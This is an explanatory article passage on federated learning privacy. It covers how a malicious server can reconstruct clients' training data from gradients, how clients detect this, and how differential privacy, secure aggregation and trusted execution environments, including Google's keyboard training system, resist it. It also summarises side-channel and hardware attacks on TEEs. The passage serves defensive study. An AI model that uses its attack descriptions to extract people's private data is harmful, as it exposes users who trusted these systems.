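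Even weak noise would probably stop the published versions of the hyperplane and verifiable attacks, because they rely on finding gaps where the difference is exactly zero. In some tests, ordinary rounding errors were enough to make the attacks lose a few records. However, weak noise gives little protection against a server that adapts its attack. To handle several local steps, Diana and colleagues replaced the exact test with a more tolerant one, and the attack still recovered at least a quarter of the records.

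Gong and colleagues tested noise on batches of 32 ImageNet photographs. With Laplace noise at ε = 10, the reconstructions had a PSNR of about 20 dB, compared with 105 dB without noise. An image at 20 dB is often still recognisable. Stronger noise significantly reduced the accuracy of training.

### Would clients notice?

Wang and Li (2025), in *Hear No Evil*, argue in more detail than Du and colleagues that clients would notice the manipulation. They claim that no attack can be both very effective and hard to detect under realistic conditions. Added layers fail almost automatically, because common machine-learning software either reports an error or ignores parameters for layers missing from the client's copy of the model. Weights set by hand leave visible patterns.

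The main counterexample is SEER, from *Hiding in Plain Sight* by Garov and colleagues (2024). Its server trains the harmful model and a secret decoder together by ordinary optimisation, so the weights have no hand-made patterns. According to Wang and Li, SEER can reconstruct an image with a chosen property from batches as large as 512. They reply that it is much less effective without batch normalisation, which many newer networks no longer use, or when the client takes several local steps. The server also needs data similar to the clients'.

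These replies work well against SEER but less well against model inconsistency. Pasquini and colleagues removed batch normalisation from their two-parameter attack because it would have made the photograph too easy to detect. They report that the attack also works with FedAvg. However, the attack reveals only whether one photograph is present, so Wang and Li's claim may still hold for attacks that reconstruct whole images.

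Pasquini and colleagues also suggest that the server could send most clients a well-trained model, which produces small gradients, and send the target an untrained one, whose large gradient should dominate the sum. They did not test this, and the result would be noisy. But both models could arise in honest training, so a client that inspected only its own copy would have no reason to suspect an attack.

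A group of hospitals with their own engineers is more likely to check for manipulation than phone owners are. Checks are still necessary when the operator has good intentions, since Gong and colleagues point out that someone who breaks into the server temporarily could run the same attack.

### What clients can check

Clients can check the parameters before training. Some attacks make convolutional layers pass images through almost unchanged. To detect this, a client can take the absolute values of the entries in each first-layer filter and divide the largest by the sum of the others. A high ratio means that the filter barely changes the image. This check takes hardly any computation, but it detects only this kind of manipulation.

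A second check examines the gradients. Garov and colleagues proposed the disaggregation signal-to-noise ratio (D-SNR), which a client calculates for each layer:

D-SNR = longest example gradient / sum of the lengths of all the others

The client takes the highest value over all layers and treats anything above 1 as suspicious. If 100 examples have equally long gradients, the value is 1/99, or about 0.01. It exceeds 1 when one gradient is more than 99 times as long as each of the others. With two examples the value can never be below 1, so the check doesn't help clients with very small batches. The client must also compute the length of every example's gradient, which is extra work unless it already clips per example.

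D-SNR detects attacks that make one example dominate the gradient, such as fishing. Wang and Li found that it misses the layer that *Robbing the Fed* adds to the model. On a ResNet-18, D-SNR stayed close to 0 before and after the manipulation, because the attack leaks many examples at once and none of them dominates. The added layer was easy to recognise by eye because its weights repeated regularly. SEER also evades D-SNR, because it trains its model to keep the value low.

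Wang and Li therefore propose a detector that runs statistical tests on the parameters before any local training. They describe it as lightweight and able to flag models trained the way SEER trains them. If it works, a suspicious client can skip the round before computing anything. However, an attacker can optimise against any fixed test, as SEER did with D-SNR.

Clients can also protect one another. In the zero-gradient attack, the other clients can see that something is wrong even though the target cannot. If they refuse to continue, too few clients remain for the server to remove the masks, and the target's update stays hidden. This defence does not work against the two-parameter attack, because honest gradients contain many zeros, especially late in training.

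### Logs and attestation

A public log would let clients compare models without contacting one another. The server publishes a fingerprint of each round's model in a record that it cannot change later, and each client checks that its own copy's fingerprint is there. A fingerprint can be as short as 32 bytes, so this adds almost no traffic. If the log allows only one model per round, the server cannot send different models to different clients unless it shows them different logs. Outside researchers could later examine the logged models if the operator also released the parameters.

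A log does not show whether a model is harmful. A server could log the model used in the hyperplane attack and send it to every client, and researchers might recognise it only after the clients had sent their gradients.

Hardware attestation lets clients check how the server produced the model. If the server's training step runs inside a trusted execution environment, the hardware can prove to clients that published code computed the new model from the previous one and the sum of the updates. The server then cannot insert altered parameters between rounds. Clients still have to trust the hardware, the starting model and the published code. Pasquini and colleagues note that a malicious server could choose a leaky architecture from the start, and attestation would only confirm that the server was running it.

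### Why noise from the client still works

The protection from clipping and noise does not depend on the server choosing the model honestly. Clipping limits each example's contribution to C, whatever function the server chooses. The privacy proof for DP-SGD also holds when the attacker chooses each round's model after seeing all the earlier noisy gradients. A malicious server can therefore strengthen its attack only up to the limit set by the privacy guarantee.

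Suppose C = 0.1 and σ = 1, and the server fills an example's clipped gradient with only the 3,072 values of a small colour image. The clipped gradient has norm 0.1, so a typical value is about 0.0018, while the noise on each has standard deviation 0.1. The server would have to repeat the attack about 3,000 times to average the noise down to the size of the values. By then ρ would exceed 1,500 and the privacy guarantee would be too weak to be useful, so a client has to limit the number of rounds as well as add noise in each.

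The server needs much less to answer a yes-or-no question. It could concentrate the whole contribution of 0.1 in one entry, where the noise is also 0.1. The ε of about 4.4 for one such step already covers this worst case.

The client has to clip its gradients before adding noise, because otherwise a server can make the gradients so large that the noise no longer hides them, as in Sami and colleagues' attack.

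Wang and Li report that commonly used differential privacy failed against SEER, while Diana and colleagues call noise added by the client the only robust defence they know of against their own attack. Both can be true if the noise in the SEER tests was weak, because differential privacy limits what any attack can learn, including SEER, but gives little protection when ε is large.

The protection holds only if the client's own software sets C, σ and the number of rounds, because a server that could change these settings could switch off the noise. The noise also has to cover everything the client sends. Batch normalisation layers keep running averages of their inputs, and if a client sends those without noise, the server can read them.

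Noise that the server promises to add gives no protection, because a malicious server can skip it. If the clients each add part of the noise instead, the protection depends on how many of them are real. When 100 clients each add noise with a tenth of the full standard deviation, the sum has the full amount, even if the server makes every client except the target send a zero gradient. Each fake client reduces the protection because it adds no noise. If only the target's gradient is nonzero, secure aggregation doesn't hide whose data produced the result, even with full noise, because the server knows that anything it learns came from the target.

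## Combining the defences in deployed systems

Noise that clients add themselves protects them even from a malicious server, but it accumulates in the sum. If 1,000 clients each add noise with standard deviation σC, the sum has √1,000 (about 32) times as much noise as necessary. If each client adds only σC/√1,000, about 3% as much, the noise in the sum is exactly σC.

In distributed differential privacy, each client clips its update, adds a small share of the noise and masks the result. Secure aggregation then reveals only the noisy sum to the server.

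Each client's share of the noise is too small to protect it without the masks. With C = 0.1 and σ = 1, the share has a standard deviation of about 0.003. If a client sent the clipped gradient of the neuron from the first section with that much noise, using the same random draws as in the section on noise, the division would return (0.18, 0.88, 0.50), close to the true input of (0.2, 0.8, 0.5). The noise in turn limits what the sum can reveal.

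### Missing and dishonest clients

When a client drops out, its share of the noise is missing from the sum. If 100 of the 1,000 clients are missing, the variance of the noise is 10% too low, and the round's ρ is 11% higher than planned. If half are missing, ρ doubles. *The Distributed Discrete Gaussian Mechanism for Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation* (Kairouz, Liu and Steinke, 2021) therefore describes the loss of privacy as gradual. The server can add the missing noise afterwards to restore the protection against people who see only the published model, but it has already seen the sum with too little noise.

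Small losses of noise from client dropout accumulate over many rounds. Jiang, Wang and Chen (2022), in *Taming Client Dropout and Improving Efficiency for Distributed Differential Privacy*, simulated 100 clients, 16 per round, using availability records from real phones. They planned for ε = 6, but the runs reached 8.6 on CIFAR-10 and 7.9 on CIFAR-100. Stopping as soon as ε reached 6 reduced accuracy by 19% to 29% compared with training without noise. Planning for half the clients to drop out worked well on CIFAR-10 but reduced accuracy by 16% on CIFAR-100.

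Their solution is for clients to add more noise than needed and for the server to subtract the excess later. Suppose the sum needs a noise variance of 100, and up to 20 of 100 clients may drop out. Each client adds noise with a variance of 1.25, so the noise from 80 clients is enough. It builds this noise from several independent pieces, each generated from a short seed. If only ten clients drop out, the other 90 have added a variance of 112.5. Each of them then reveals the seeds of pieces with a combined variance of about 0.14, and the server regenerates those pieces and subtracts them. This leaves a variance of exactly 100, and the server never sees a sum with less noise.

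A client that takes part but adds no noise does the same damage undetected. If the server fills the cohort with 999 fake clients, only the target's own noise remains, at 3% of the planned standard deviation, and ρ is 1,000 times higher than planned. Jiang and colleagues rely on registered keys to stop a server from inventing clients, and suggest cryptographic proofs that it chose the cohort at random.

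### Noise in whole numbers

The masks in secure aggregation work only on whole numbers, so the noise must also be in whole numbers. If each client added ordinary Gaussian noise and rounded the result, the server would receive a sum of 1,000 separately rounded values, which the standard privacy proof does not cover.

Kairouz and colleagues instead round the update first and then add discrete Gaussian noise, which takes only whole-number values. The probability of drawing x is proportional to exp(−x²/2s²), where s sets the spread. A sum of such draws is not exactly discrete Gaussian, but it is very close. For two draws with s² = 3, the probability of any total differs from its discrete Gaussian value by at most about one part in a trillion.

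Clients round each entry of an update up or down at random so that the average stays correct. An entry of 42.3 becomes 43 with probability 30% and 42 with probability 70%. However, rounding can make an update longer than the clipping norm. Suppose an update has a million entries of 0.01, so its length is 10. After rounding, about 10,000 entries become 1 and the rest become 0, which gives a length of 100. The noise would have to be ten times larger to hide the update equally well.

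Rounding can increase an update's norm. Clients avoid most of this increase by multiplying the update by a large factor before rounding, and by repeating the rounding if the norm is still too large. A larger factor needs a larger modulus, which makes messages longer. With 16 bits per entry, Kairouz and colleagues nearly matched the accuracy achieved when a trusted server adds the noise.

Google uses shared noise for Smart Text Selection, an Android feature that predicts which text a person wants to select. *Distributed differential privacy for federated learning* (Hartmann and Kairouz, 2023) reports that 12 bits per entry were enough to match a trusted server. To maintain model quality, Google chose so little noise that ε was in the hundreds. The noise still reduced memorisation of planted test phrases by more than half, but an ε that large gives almost no guarantee to someone whose data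 an attacker can narrow down to a few candidates. Hartmann and Kairouz acknowledge that a malicious server could get round the protection with fake clients or by tampering with the key exchange.

### Four ways to place the trust

| Arrangement | Who must be trustworthy | Accuracy cost | What breaks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each client adds the full noise | Nobody outside the client's own device | Highest: about 32 times more noise in a sum of 1,000 updates | Too many rounds, or an ε set too high to save accuracy |
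| Clients share the noise, with secure aggregation | Enough of the other clients, and whoever vouches for their keys | Close to a trusted server's for the same kind of noise | Dropouts, fake clients, false keys |
| A trusted server adds the noise | The server's operator | Low | An operator or intruder who reads the updates or skips the noise |
| A program in a TEE adds the noise | The hardware maker, and people who check the published code | Low | Physical attacks, side channels, flaws in the code |

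How well shared noise works depends on the training method. Eichner, Ramage and colleagues (2024) point out in *Confidential Federated Computations* that substantial gaps remain between what a trusted server and secure aggregation can achieve, because the best methods need either carefully controlled random sampling or the noise from earlier rounds. Clients that added noise in one round may be offline in the next, so it is hard for them to coordinate, whereas a server or a TEE can store the noise.

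### Google's keyboard before the new system

Gboard, Google's keyboard for Android, used this kind of method with a trusted server. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) explain in *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* that phones train only while they are charging and on an unmetered network, so the server cannot sample them uniformly at random. Without random sampling, DP-SGD loses its privacy amplification and needs much more noise.

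Google used DP-FTRL (differentially private follow-the-regularised-leader), which adds noise to running totals of the updates. The model after 1,000 rounds depends on the sum of all the updates. With independent noise in each round, the noise in that sum is √1,000, or about 32, times as large as in one round. DP-FTRL groups the rounds into blocks of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and adds noise once to each block's total. Any running total up to round 1,000 then combines at most ten blocks. Each update belongs to up to ten blocks, so each block needs about √10 times as much noise for the same privacy, but the noise in a running total is still at most about ten times that of a single round.

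The privacy guarantee depends on how often a phone takes part and how many rounds pass between its turns. Google set a timer on each phone that kept it out of training for a day or more after each turn. A larger cohort also helps because it allows more noise. In tests on more than three languages, cohorts of 6,500 phones with a noise multiplier of 7 gave about the same accuracy as cohorts of 500 phones with a multiplier of 0.54.

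According to *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (2023), the first model with a formal guarantee was a Spanish next-word predictor in February 2022, with ρ = 0.81. Xu and colleagues then reported more than twenty models with ρ between 0.2 and 2. Only two of those used secure aggregation, and the server still added the noise in both, so users had to trust the server to add it.

### Training on encrypted uploads

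Daly, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward provably private learning from federated data*, describe the system that replaces this one. Phones no longer compute gradients, but upload encrypted training examples, and Google computes the gradients in TEEs on AMD and Intel processors. The process works as follows:

1. A phone fetches an encryption key from a key service, which itself runs in a group of TEEs.
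2. The phone checks a public log for the key service's software and for an access policy. The policy contains the training program and identifies the software that may run it.
3. The phone encrypts its examples, ties them to the policy and uploads them.
4. The key service gives decryption keys only to TEEs running the software named in the policy.
5. A main TEE runs the training program and hands out work to other TEEs after checking their software.
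6. The program combines the phones' contributions with differential privacy and releases only the noisy models.

Outsiders can read the program in the log and check how it limits each contribution and adds noise. With the earlier system, they could inspect the phone software with considerable effort, but not the server software. The operator can still load settings or a private data-processing step while the program runs, so auditors have to confirm from the published code that these cannot weaken the guarantee.

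Restarts need care because a program that repeats a round after a crash draws new noise, and an operator who received both versions could average them to reduce the noise. Suppose a program releases a model every ten rounds and crashes in round 206. The key service lets it resume from the encrypted state saved after any of rounds 200 to 205, but no earlier. Takagi and Hasegawa (2026), in *Securing Private Federated Learning in a Malicious Setting*, warn that simple TEE designs also allow forking attacks, in which an operator runs several copies of the program from the same state. They propose a smaller TEE component that produces proofs of the server's actions, and some of the clients check these proofs.

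### What the new system gained

Because the program has all the uploads before training starts, it can use every device equally often and space each device's turns as far apart as possible. The table compares the two systems for an English language model after 5,000 rounds, with 6,500 devices per round.

| | Earlier system | TEE system |
|---|---|---|
| Most rounds any device joined | 8 | 3 |
| Fewest rounds between a device's turns | 561 | 1,822 |
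| Noise multiplier needed for ρ = 0.232 | 9.54 | 5.16 |

The earlier system would have needed a value of 9.54 to give the same guarantee. It actually ran with 7.38, so its guarantee was weaker.

Training also reached more people. Over 38 days, the earlier system for a Japanese model used data from 8.5 million of the 35.5 million devices that were available at some point. It favoured phones that were often available or free at unpopular hours. The new system used all 17.8 million uploads it collected in about six days.

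Google then tested an English model on users, with 3.5 million devices in each group. The new model had ρ = 0.215, compared with 0.641 for the production model, adjusted for the same noise method. Typing speed and the share of words that users modified stayed about the same. Training took three weeks instead of two months.

To compare these values with other guarantees, ρ can be converted to ε by

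ε = ρ + 2√(ρ · ln(1/δ))

For an illustrative δ of 10⁻¹⁰, this gives an ε of about 4.7 for the new model and 8.3 for the old one. ε falls by less than the threefold reduction in ρ because it grows roughly with the square root of ρ here. Balle and colleagues' limit on the chance of recovering the number plate with four unknown digits falls from 0.68% to 0.13%. The guarantee covers everything one device contributes to one model. A phone that contributes to ten such models has a combined ρ of 2.15, or an ε of about 16.

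### Size and sampling

The largest model Google has trained this way has 10 million parameters, less than a tenth as many as the smallest GPT-2 model. Daly and colleagues expect that much larger models will need GPUs inside the protected environment.

Ge, Qu and colleagues (2026) found in *Towards TEE-Certified DP* that differentially private training of language models took 8.0 to 9.2 times as long entirely inside a processor's trusted execution environment (TEE) as on ordinary GPUs. Only the newest GPUs offer full protection themselves. In the method they propose, unprotected GPUs compute the gradients, while a TEE adds the noise and recomputes random samples of the GPUs' work. This adds only 4.4% to 14.9% to the training time. The method can show that the company training the model added the noise, but it doesn't hide the examples from the company, because the company's GPUs handle readable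 data.

The operator of Google's system can see which uploads each round uses, so the privacy guarantee cannot include amplification by sampling. Daly and colleagues suggest shuffling the uploads in a way that outsiders can verify, or having the program request more uploads than it needs and choose among them in secret. Either change would lower ρ without adding noise.

### Side channels and attacks on the hardware

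A TEE encrypts its memory, but the machine's operator can still observe the program's behaviour from outside. Bell-Clark, Cheu and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening Confidential Federated Compute against Side-channel Attacks*, showed how an insider could exploit this in Google's platform. They studied queries that count users by category, such as app and phone type.

Suppose fake users submit entries for five apps, all on Android, and the target's entry arrives last. If the target uses Reddit on Android, that category already exists, and the encrypted message to the next TEE is 190 bytes long. If the target uses Reddit on an iPhone, the program adds a category and the message grows to 217 bytes. The insider can therefore learn from the message's length which phone the target has, however much noise the final result contains.

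Memory use leaks information in a similar way. A table of categories grows in fixed jumps, so an attacker can use fake users to fill it to just below the next jump and see whether the target's entry triggers it. Google now adds a random amount of padding to messages, and Bell-Clark and colleagues propose randomising when tables grow. Four other channels remain open research problems: the timing of messages, which data a program reads or writes, which code it runs, and when its stored data changes.

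The training program probably leaks through different channels. Its gradients are the same size whatever people typed, so message lengths should reveal less. But a language model looks up a row of its vocabulary table for each word, so an operator who could see which rows the program read might learn the words.

Tools for this kind of observation already exist. Bell-Clark and colleagues describe how *SNPeek*, by Zhang, Cheu and colleagues, can reveal each block of memory an AMD-based TEE requests. *TDXRay* (Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues, 2026) studies the same problem on Intel's equivalent and notes that most deployments exclude such channels from their threat models.

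In October 2025, researchers showed that someone with physical access could defeat the encryption on current servers by placing a device between the processor and its memory. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) confirms the attack and states that the company plans no fix, because its protection does not cover physical attacks. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) takes the same position.

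*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports a software attack on AMD's EPYC Milan processors that needs no physical access. It extracts the seed used to derive the keys a processor uses to prove what it is running. An attacker with those keys could pass off an unprotected machine as a TEE, and phones would send it data.

### Does uploading the data reduce the risk or move it?

The new system reduces the risk from an operator who cheats only in software. Google can no longer skip the noise or read an upload unless it breaks the hardware or publishes a flawed program that others could spot. Fake users do not weaken the noise, because the program adds the full amount itself.

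If the hardware fails, however, an attacker gets the text itself, without clipping or noise, and potentially from millions of people. This is worse than a failure of secure aggregation, which exposes model updates from one cohort that the attacker still has to invert. Expiring keys limit how far back the exposure reaches, but Daly and colleagues describe the expiry as enforced on a best-effort basis.

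The data centre's operator is the most likely physical attacker because it can reach the machines, but it is also the party the system is meant to restrain. Eichner and colleagues argue that privacy holds if either the hardware's guarantees hold or nobody on the operator's side exploits a weakness. They left physical attacks and side channels out of scope in their first version, and want to combine TEEs with cryptography later. Google's May 2026 system for usage statistics already combines the two, but training is harder to protect this way because the program has to read the examples.

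Phones could instead upload gradients to the TEEs, so that a TEE failure would expose only gradients. But a gradient is useful only for the version of the model that produced it, so the program could no longer choose freely when to use each phone's data, and that freedom produced most of the gain in accuracy and privacy. For keyboard users, who previously relied on a server whose noise they could not check, the move to TEEs is probably an improvement, as long as the company that runs the hardware cannot break into it.

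### Other deployments

In Meta's Papaya system, phones compute updates and a trusted execution environment (TEE) helps to combine them, without waiting for a whole cohort to finish. According to Eichner and colleagues, each phone hides its update with a random mask and sends the mask's encrypted seed to the TEE. Outsiders cannot verify Papaya as they can Google's system.

Apple has used federated learning for personalised speech recognition in Siri and for its QuickType keyboard. Eichner and colleagues describe a system in which phones encrypt updates with keys that last for one round, and the server combines them in memory with differential privacy. Apple had not published the code for the phones or the server. Ge and colleagues cite a report that one component of Apple's differential privacy software uploaded unprotected data because the protection was switched off, the kind of error that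 outside checks are meant to catch.

Hospitals have jointly trained models on medical records, and banks have done so on payment data to detect fraud. Daly and colleagues mention both but do not describe the defences used. Splitting the noise among participants helps such small groups much less than it helps phones. With five hospitals, each would have to add about 45% of the full noise, compared with 3% for each of 1,000 phones, and one missing hospital would raise ρ by 25%. However, a few institutions can sign contracts, check one another's software and make sure that everyone takes part in every round, as the drug companies in the earlier example did.
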